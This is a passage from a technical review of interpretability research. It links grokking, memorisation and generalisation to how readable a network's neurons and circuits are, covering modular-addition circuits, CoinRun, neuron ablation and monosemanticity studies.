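Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. It typically happened when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose together. On some operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

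Grokking is useful here because training accuracy is almost perfect before and after the jump, so the two networks differ in how well they generalise but not in how well they fit their training data. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of some networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a circle, which was an early hint that the network is tidier after the jump.

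### Adding by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, to generalise.

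The algorithm places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding their angles. Let $P$ be the modulus, $k$ a whole number called the frequency, and $w = 2\pi k/P$. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding, which assigns a list of numbers to each input symbol, turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply these values together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

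$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output layer gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the $c$ with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $P$, which means $c$ is the correct answer.

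For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. With $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. The angle for 3 has a cosine of −0.901 and a sine of 0.434, and the angle for 5 has a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of −0.975. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782, which is the position of the number 1. The table shows the scores from step 3 for $k = 1$, for $k = 2$, and for the two added together.

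| Answer $c$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answers get 62% of the winning score, and with two they get 20%. The problem is worse modulo 113, where a single frequency would give the closest wrong answers 99.8% of the winning score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

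They tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, but keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. Few networks have an explanation this complete, and in this one the parts of the algorithm mostly correspond to individual neurons.

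### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs, so it falls as the circuit for adding improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has memorised the answers and rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit instead.

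| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall. Restricted loss stays high. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. Training and test loss stay flat. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply. |

The circuit therefore forms well before test performance improves. Until then, the memorised solution is still present and presumably interferes with the answers to new pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute its removal to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Both solutions fit the training data, but the circuit does so with smaller weights, so the penalty gradually removes the memorised one. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

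The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. The explanation predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data. The other was "semi-grokking", a late improvement that stops short of perfect test accuracy.

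In this network, readable structure goes with generalisation but appears first. At epoch 9,000, a researcher who knew what to look for would find most of a readable circuit, although the network still did badly on new pairs.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually derive measures of readable structure from the finished network and then apply them to earlier versions. These measures would miss an early structure that was readable but different. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the final output weights of Pythia-160M, a small language model, described those weights well but failed on early versions of them. An early network can seem more disorganised than it is because the tool was made for a later one.

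### Tidy embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, explain why structure in the embeddings should help with new sums. Their simplest network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and answers 14 each time.

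For ordinary addition, all such coincidences hold if the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues counted how many held in each trained network and used them to predict its accuracy. Their predictions matched the measured accuracy well. For the numbers 0 to 9, their theory predicted that networks would need about 40% of the possible sums to find the evenly spaced arrangement reliably, and experiments showed a sharp change at about that point.

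They also varied the learning rates and weight decay. Depending on these settings, a network generalised promptly, generalised late, only memorised, or failed even to memorise. With better settings, a network can therefore form a tidy representation without the delay seen in grokking.

This result concerns the arrangement of the embeddings, not individual neurons, because rotating the line of evenly spaced points would leave the sums intact.

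*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. Patterns appeared in the embeddings before test accuracy rose, and when the embeddings stayed fixed at their initial random values, grokking did not occur. So in that network, learning the embeddings was necessary for late generalisation. But fixing the embeddings prevents every kind of change in them, so the experiment does not show that the change had to be interpretable.

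A late jump in accuracy also does not by itself show that a representation has become tidier. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers to reorganise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did this by controlling the size of the initial weights.

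### Traces of the same picture in language models

Larger models use similar methods for arithmetic, so the readable circuit is not peculiar to tiny networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out into a spiral, and add by rotating it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, compared models with and without pretraining on general text. The pretrained models used low-frequency features to estimate the size of an answer and high-frequency features for details such as whether it was odd or even. Models that learned addition from scratch used only low-frequency features and were less accurate, but giving a new model pretrained embeddings restored its accuracy. Neither study followed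 a model through the moment when it began to generalise.

That moment is harder to define for a language model, which sees most of its training text only once. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They separated pairs whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from pairs whose key phrase had not. In models with 35 to 130 million parameters, accuracy on five grammatical patterns generally reached 80% for the familiar phrases before it did for the new ones. They left a sixth pattern, which showed no delay, out of the main analysis.

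For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues then subtracted the activations for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one. After the model had generalised, the average of these differences better distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for unfamiliar phrases. But the individual differences were spread over more dimensions. The researchers measured this spread by effective rank, which is 2 if the differences are split equally between two directions and about 1.4 if the split is 90 to 10. So the representation of grammar became less compact, whereas the adding network came to rely on just a few frequencies.

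A weakness of the comparison is that the "before" model had trained for only 100 steps. It had learned little, so it is not equivalent to a network that has memorised its training data. Some of the change may be due to early training rather than generalisation.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten snapshots of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, different texts' routes through the experts became more alike. The choice of experts also became more consistent from one layer to the next, and both measures tracked the model's benchmark scores. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from memorising each text separately to sharing knowledge between texts.

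Muckatira and colleagues object that the benchmark scores were measured after additional fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to pretraining. The clearest examples of delay come from benchmark questions that Li and colleagues grouped by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, and a group chosen this way is bound to show a jump at about that time. In any case, two texts can use the same experts whether or not anyone can interpret the neurons inside those experts.

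### Training on more varied levels

Changing the training data is another way to produce networks that generalise differently. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful actions, to teach a convolutional network to play the video game CoinRun. The player has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels the network trained on.

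To find features, the researchers split the activations of one layer into a few combinations of channels that tend to be active together. Some of these combinations corresponded to objects in the game. When they edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The label "buzzsaw" was therefore largely right, but it was incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

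They then trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers judged which features were readable, without being told how many levels each network had been trained on. The table averages the success rates over the two networks and the readability judgements over the four combinations of network and researcher.

| Training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged readable | Range of judgements |
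|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so they differ in how well they generalise. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the share of readable features stayed low. That share rose mostly between 1,000 and 30,000 levels.

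Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network tends to develop readable features at one level of abstraction, such as edges or whole objects, when its training data vary enough at that level, and only then. They argue that without enough diversity, a network can succeed by memorising, so training doesn't push it to learn general features, which they expect to be the interpretable ones. With enough diversity, they expect interpretable features to arise usually but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

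The level of abstraction matters because readable features were much easier to find in the third of the network's five convolutional layers than in the others. This layer detects objects, and the arrangement of objects varies between CoinRun levels. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. The later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

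Hilton and colleagues still call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Judging the features was subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. They tried to extend the result by randomising the game's graphics as well, but the images generated to show what a neuron detected were still unreadable. They suggest that variety may help only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

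No later study seems to have tested the hypothesis directly. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) also found that training on more levels narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones, this time in games with several players, but it did not measure readability. The CoinRun experiment shows that changing the data affects both generalisation and readability. Varied data could produce each separately, so the experiment doesn't show that generalisation causes readability.

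### The opposite trend in an image classifier

Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and, after each epoch, calculated its Machine Interpretability Score, their automated version of the forced-choice test. The untrained network already scored above chance because many of its units responded to colour. In the first epoch the score jumped to about 0.93, mainly because the later layers improved. It then declined over the rest of training while accuracy rose.

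Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors are useful early on (an image containing blue, for example, is more likely to show a fish) and that complex ones gradually replace them. The units whose scores fell most fit this suggestion, but the researchers do not claim to have a definite answer.

This result avoids the main problem with the comparison of 835 networks, because the architecture and data never change. But it comes from only one training run, and anything that increases steadily during training would correlate negatively with a declining score. The correlation with accuracy therefore does not show that accuracy causes the decline.

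### How both trends can be right

These experiments measure different kinds of improvement. The adding network and the CoinRun networks had nearly perfect results on their training data throughout the comparison, but the source of those results changed from memory to something more general. The ResNet-50 had learned very little after one epoch, so its accuracy rose because it learned more, rather than by replacing memorised answers with a rule.

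The tasks also differ in how much there is to learn. One rule covers all 12,769 sums modulo 113, so a network that learns the rule can discard everything else. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and no short rule covers them all. To tell two similar terriers apart, a network needs features more specific than "blue" or "furry", and many of those features will be hard to put into words.

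How researchers measure readability also matters. Nanda and colleagues explained a whole circuit, and Hilton and colleagues examined combinations of channels, while the Machine Interpretability Score is based on the most extreme activations of single units. By a similar test, even the adding network could look unreadable. A cosine wave at 42, one of the network's key frequencies, is highest at 0, 35, 78, 70 and 43. Anyone who saw only those five numbers would probably call a neuron that followed the wave polysemantic, even though, with the right formula, it is one of the best-understood neurons in any network.

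This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by applying both kinds of measure to the same networks. One could train image classifiers that all fit their training data but generalise to different degrees, then compare individual units and whole circuits in each. If the units became easier to interpret as generalisation improved, the decline in the ResNet-50 would probably reflect the growing complexity of what it had learned.

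### Rules and exceptions in one representation

Modular addition has no exceptions, so the network loses nothing when weight decay removes what it memorised. Most tasks do have exceptions. In English, the past tense of "jump" follows a rule, but a speaker has to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies whether a network can learn a rule and memorise exceptions at the same time.

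In their model, a linear rule labels most of the training examples, and the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ get random labels, which stand for isolated facts. The network should apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels it saw in training. A linear classifier can't do both well, because one that follows the rule perfectly gets half of the random labels wrong.

Kernel methods, which use fixed nonlinear features and train only the weights on top of them, can do better. In the limit of very large problems, their performance depends on two properties of the features. The strength of the linear part, $\mu_1$, determines how well they learn the rule, and the strength of the nonlinear part, $\mu_\star$, determines how well they store facts. For a squared-error loss, the best balance is

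$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

This ratio is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.83 when 20% are, so the nonlinear part needs to be stronger when there are more facts to recall. At the best balance, the method recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as any method of this type can.

Farné and colleagues then tested learned representations. The training set had 6,144 small photographs, including 1,228 of cars. The cats and dogs were labelled correctly, while each car was labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. After training each network, they froze its representation and fitted new output weights with different penalties on their size. With random, untrained features, the output weights that best distinguished new cats from new dogs failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. A trained two-layer network reduced this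 conflict between memorising the cars and classifying new animals. With a trained four-layer network, the output weights that were best on new cats and dogs still reproduced every car's label.

A representation can therefore support both a general rule and more than a thousand arbitrary exceptions, so a network that generalises has not necessarily stopped memorising. Jermyn's extension of Henighan and colleagues' toy networks suggested the same. The test with photographs may be easier than one with real exceptions, because all its exceptions were cars and the rule applied only to cats and dogs. Real exceptions can look much like the cases that follow the rule, as irregular verbs look like regular ones.

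Farné and colleagues do not explain how training produces such a representation, and they caution that the four-layer network's advantage may not be due to its depth. They also did not examine individual neurons, which could all mix the rule with the exceptions.

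## Experiments that make neurons more or less selective and measure accuracy

The comparisons and training runs described so far cannot show how selectivity alone affects accuracy, because the architecture, the data or the amount of training also changed. In an intervention, the researcher makes the neurons more or less selective and then measures accuracy.

Some researchers delete neurons from a trained network, which tests whether that network relies on them. Others change the training so that it rewards or penalises selective neurons, which tests whether a network needs to develop them. The two tests can give different answers because a network may have redundant neurons. If five neurons all responded selectively to cats in the same way, the network would stay accurate after losing any one of them, but it might do badly if training had prevented all five from forming.

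### Deleting neurons from finished networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted neurons from three kinds of network: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To delete a neuron, they fixed its activation at zero for every input.

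When neurons were deleted in random order, networks trained on partly or fully shuffled labels, which they had to memorise, lost accuracy on the training images faster than networks trained on correct labels. Networks that generalised better were also more robust to deletion when no labels were shuffled. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and data, the five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy.

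Morcos and colleagues expected this because memorising a list takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, so a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to matter. But robustness to deletion doesn't show that a network is easy to read. A network with several identical cat neurons and one that spread every class thinly over all its neurons would both be robust, but only the first would be easy to read.

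They therefore also tested whether the neurons that look most readable matter most. They measured each neuron's class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. If a neuron averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else, its selectivity is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. A neuron with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that is active for a single class scores 1.

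Selective neurons were no more important than neurons that respond to many classes. In the digit network, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.43, so deleting a selective neuron tended to do less damage, although most of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective neurons did no more damage than deleting others. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to deletion and their neurons less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead researchers about how networks work. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

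### Small overall losses and large losses for one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that deleting one neuron barely changes overall accuracy, but looked at accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its neurons responded to beds. Deleting that neuron lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

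The difference arises because overall accuracy is an average across classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points. Deleting any one of more than half the neurons in this network's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Deleting the ten neurons that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while deleting randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

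The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will look big partly by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer and deleted random directions instead of neurons, which did less damage to the worst-hit class. They also found that deleting more selective neurons did more damage to the worst-hit class. So selective neurons are useful, but each for only a few classes, and averaging over hundreds of classes hides the effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

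Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the network with dropout on the last convolutional layer. Information about each class became more spread out, and far fewer neurons matched a labelled concept under Network Dissection. Accuracy was about 2 points lower. But Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout made neurons clearer in VGG-13, so its effect on readability seems to depend on the network or the measure.

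Switching off a few neurons can severely damage a language model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes three critical neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one of these neurons switched off, 46% with two off and 0.0005% with all three off. However, a neuron can be critical to a model without representing anything a person could name.

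*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) comes closer to the question of readability by examining "Rosetta neurons", which have a close match in another, separately trained model. According to the paper's theory, networks isolate their most important or frequent features in these neurons. In Pythia-160M, they made up 2,672 of 36,864 neurons, or about 7%. Deleting them harmed the model's predictions far more than deleting the same number of other neurons from the same layers. If the theory is right, the damage could come from the features' importance rather than from how neatly the neurons represent them.

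### Rewarding and penalising selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that deletion cannot show whether networks need to learn selective neurons, because a finished network has already organised itself around the neurons it has. They changed the training loss instead:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

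The first term is the usual classification loss, which compares the correct label $y_c$ with the network's predicted probability $\hat{y}_c$ for each class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the neurons' class selectivity, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative $\alpha$ penalises it. The average leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to give an answer.

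Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each of three convolutional networks at every setting. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images in each.

| Network and images | Usual selectivity | Test accuracy with less selectivity | Test accuracy with more selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22; back to about its original level at 0.12 | Down at every setting, to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$ |
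| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged at 2.5 times less selectivity; about 2 points lower near zero | About 5 points lower at $\alpha = 0.7$ |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lower at a fifth of the selectivity; about 1 point lower at a tenth | Down even at $\alpha = 0.1$ |

The networks therefore learned more class selectivity than they needed, and pushing it higher always reduced accuracy.

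Training could satisfy the penalty by rotating a network's selectivity away from the neuron axes, as in the example with cars and cats. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the rotation of each layer that maximised selectivity. On average, even this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so training had not simply rotated the selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, which suggests that clear information about the classes was still there but no longer lined up with single neurons.

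The effects also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers reproduced much of the gain on Tiny ImageNet. Applying the same penalty to only the last three gained less than half a point on Tiny ImageNet and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Early layers typically detect edges and colours, which many classes share, so rewarding class selectivity there works against useful features. This can explain only part of the harm from extra selectivity, because rewarding it in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy. Neurons that had stopped responding altogether were not the main cause either. A modified ReLU eliminated them from ResNet-20 without restoring its accuracy.

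The 2-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret, because a network can easily overfit when there are few training images per class, and many kinds of penalty reduce overfitting. Comparing the result with that of a penalty that constrained the network equally without changing selectivity would show whether selectivity itself was the problem. There seems to be no replication from 2025 or 2026, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment on a large language model.

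### Why class selectivity is a poor proxy for readability

Even if class selectivity harms accuracy, readability may not, because a neuron can have one without the other. The table shows four invented neurons in a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each has an average activation of 1 for the classes listed and 0 for the rest.

| Active for | Class selectivity | Easy to describe? |
|---|---|---|
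| Cats | 1.00 | Yes |
| Cats and ships | 0.80 | No, the two are unrelated |
| Cats, dogs, deer and horses | 0.50 | Yes, it detects fur |
| All ten classes, wherever there is a vertical edge | 0.00 | Yes |

For the second neuron, the other nine classes average 1/9, so the selectivity is (1 − 0.11)/(1 + 0.11), or 0.8. The polysemantic neuron scores higher than the fur detector and the edge detector, which are both monosemantic. A penalty on class selectivity could turn a cat neuron into a fur neuron, which is just as easy to interpret, or into one that responds to a mixture of unrelated features. Leavitt and Morcos didn't ask people to interpret the neurons, so their results don't show which happened.

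The index can also give a high score to neurons that contribute very little. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a neuron active for only ten cat pictures has a perfect selectivity of 1. They compared the index with precision, which is the share of a neuron's 1,000 most activating test images that belong to the most common class among them. The same neuron has a precision of only 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.1. In practice, penalising selectivity lowered both measures, but strongly rewarding it in ResNet-20 affected them less consistently.

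### Suppressing monosemantic neurons or encouraging them

Later studies tried to change monosemanticity and reached opposite conclusions. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) suppressed monosemantic neurons to improve performance. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) disputed that paper's evidence and argued for encouraging such neurons. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that monosemantic features make networks more robust. Each study used a different proxy for monosemanticity.

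| Study | Stand-in for monosemanticity | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | How unusual an activation is for its neuron | Less | Average score on language tasks up from 79.6 to 80.5; ImageNet accuracy up by 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| Yan and colleagues | How different the activations for different inputs are | More | Share of acceptable answers up by 1 to 13 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sparse features that are never negative, or features from a sparse autoencoder | More | Little change with correct labels; up to 13.7 points higher with wrong ones |

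In the Pythia language models, switching off a neuron for French raised the loss on French text less in a larger model than in a smaller one. Wang and colleagues inferred from this that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. But a larger model could have several neurons for French, in which case losing one would do little harm even if all of them were monosemantic.

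To find neurons to suppress, they scored each activation $z$ by its squared distance from the neuron's average $\bar{z}$, divided by the neuron's variance $S^2$:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

Suppose a cat neuron usually has an activation of 1 and reaches 7 for a picture of a cat. During training, the method passes 1 to the later layers instead of 7, so they have to learn to recognise cats from other neurons. If the method did only this, training would adjust the earlier layers to produce a higher value next time, perhaps 8, because a higher value would have reduced the error. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of that adjustment, so the value falls towards 6.

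The gains were small, and they may not have come from reduced monosemanticity. The simpler replacements, which made neurons more monosemantic by the paper's measurements, did almost as well on two of the three image networks. They reached 81.0% and 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.1% and 83.4% for the full method before tuning. However, the researchers measured monosemanticity on the third and largest network, where neither the simpler replacements nor the untuned method improved accuracy. The score also doesn't measure whether a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that is rarely active but responds to both cats and ships would score highly too.

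A follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), checked the score against neurons that classifiers had identified as monosemantic, and found that it was higher when the matching feature was present. It then compared 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The larger the model, the less selective its neurons were for any labelled feature. This is more systematic evidence than the French neuron, but the labels were broad categories, such as the language of a text. Larger models may have neurons for finer features, as Gurnee and colleagues observed, and a neuron dedicated to one chemical term would look unselective in this test. Wang and colleagues also moved the suppression to pretraining, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and report that it was effective.

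Yan and colleagues looked for the trend with size in other models and did not find it. By a measure based on each neuron's weights, the two largest GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than a medium-sized one, while the still larger GPT-Neo was less monosemantic than all three. They therefore compared versions of the same model. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the measure in the early layers. They then added a penalty that makes activations less correlated:

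$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \lVert zz^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here $z$ holds the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the double bars add up the squared differences between the two. On a test with toxic prompts, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44% to 56% for Llama 2 7B, but by only 1 point for Llama 3 8B. GPT-3.5 graded the answers and marked down excessive hedging, so part of the gain may reflect a change in style.

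Less correlated activations don't necessarily mean that neurons are monosemantic. Yan and colleagues' measure for Llama compares the directions of the activations for different inputs, so it would give the car and cat neurons the same score before and after the rotation that made them polysemantic. The experiment is better evidence that varied representations help this kind of training than that monosemantic neurons help it.

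Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing generalisation under difficult conditions. They trained a ResNet-18 without labels, by teaching it to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. They made its features more monosemantic either by forbidding negative values during this training, which also makes the features sparse, or by adding a sparse autoencoder afterwards. They then trained a linear classifier on the features, with some labels replaced by wrong ones. The table gives test accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

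| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

A network can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the wrong labels are spread over 99 classes and the correct label is about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. The more monosemantic features also did better when the researchers added noise to the test images. When they fine-tuned whole networks on few examples, the non-negative version had lower training accuracy but higher validation accuracy, which suggests that it overfitted less.

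These results are evidence against the idea that readable features always reduce accuracy, but they don't show that the benefit comes from giving each neuron one meaning. As with the cars and cats, rotating the non-negative features could make every neuron polysemantic, and a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent would be just as accurate. The advantage must therefore come from how the images are arranged in the space, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it comes from better separated features. Training for monosemantic neurons may be one way to produce such an arrangement.

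The three studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they changed different properties and tested them on different tasks. None of their proxies for interpretability measures how well a person understands a neuron. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes whether to inhibit or encourage monosemanticity as an unsettled question.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) have since given a theoretical argument for encouraging selectivity. They trained small networks on artificial data in which every input belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster has its own rule for the value to predict. Many neurons specialised in one cluster, even though the networks were given no cluster labels. In an experiment with 25 clusters and ReLU neurons, about 16% of the active neurons had weights that matched a single cluster's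 rule, and about two-thirds of those got more than half of their activation energy (the average squared activation) from that cluster. Roughly one active neuron in ten therefore met both criteria for being monosemantic. For one type of gated neuron the share was about four in ten, and networks with gated neurons also learned from fewer examples.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that such a network can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of clusters. Methods that use one small set of directions for all inputs need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial. Specialised neurons could therefore help a network generalise from limited data, at least when the data fall into groups with different rules. However, this result compares the network with a different kind of method, rather than with the same network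 when its neurons are prevented from specialising. Researchers could test that second comparison using a penalty like Leavitt and Morcos's.

### Features that generalise but that people cannot see

The experiments so far all changed the neurons, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that changed the training images. Their results are relevant to whether people can understand the features that make a network accurate, however neatly the network arranges them.

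An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person sees no difference. Ilyas and colleagues attribute such errors to non-robust features, patterns in the data that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

A pattern can be both useful and invisible. Suppose that pictures have 1,000 pixels, and each pixel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In cat pictures, every pixel is also shifted by 0.1, up or down according to a fixed, random-looking pattern. In dog pictures the shifts are reversed. No single pixel is very informative, but a network that adds them all up according to the pattern gets an average of +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 32, so it can tell them apart 99.9% of the time. Shifting each pixel by 0.2 towards the dog pattern, a fifth of its normal variation,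 makes the network classify a typical cat as a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain patterns like this. They altered each training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat got the label "cat". The images looked almost unchanged to a person, so the labels looked wrong. A new network trained only on these images still achieved good accuracy on ordinary test images with correct labels.

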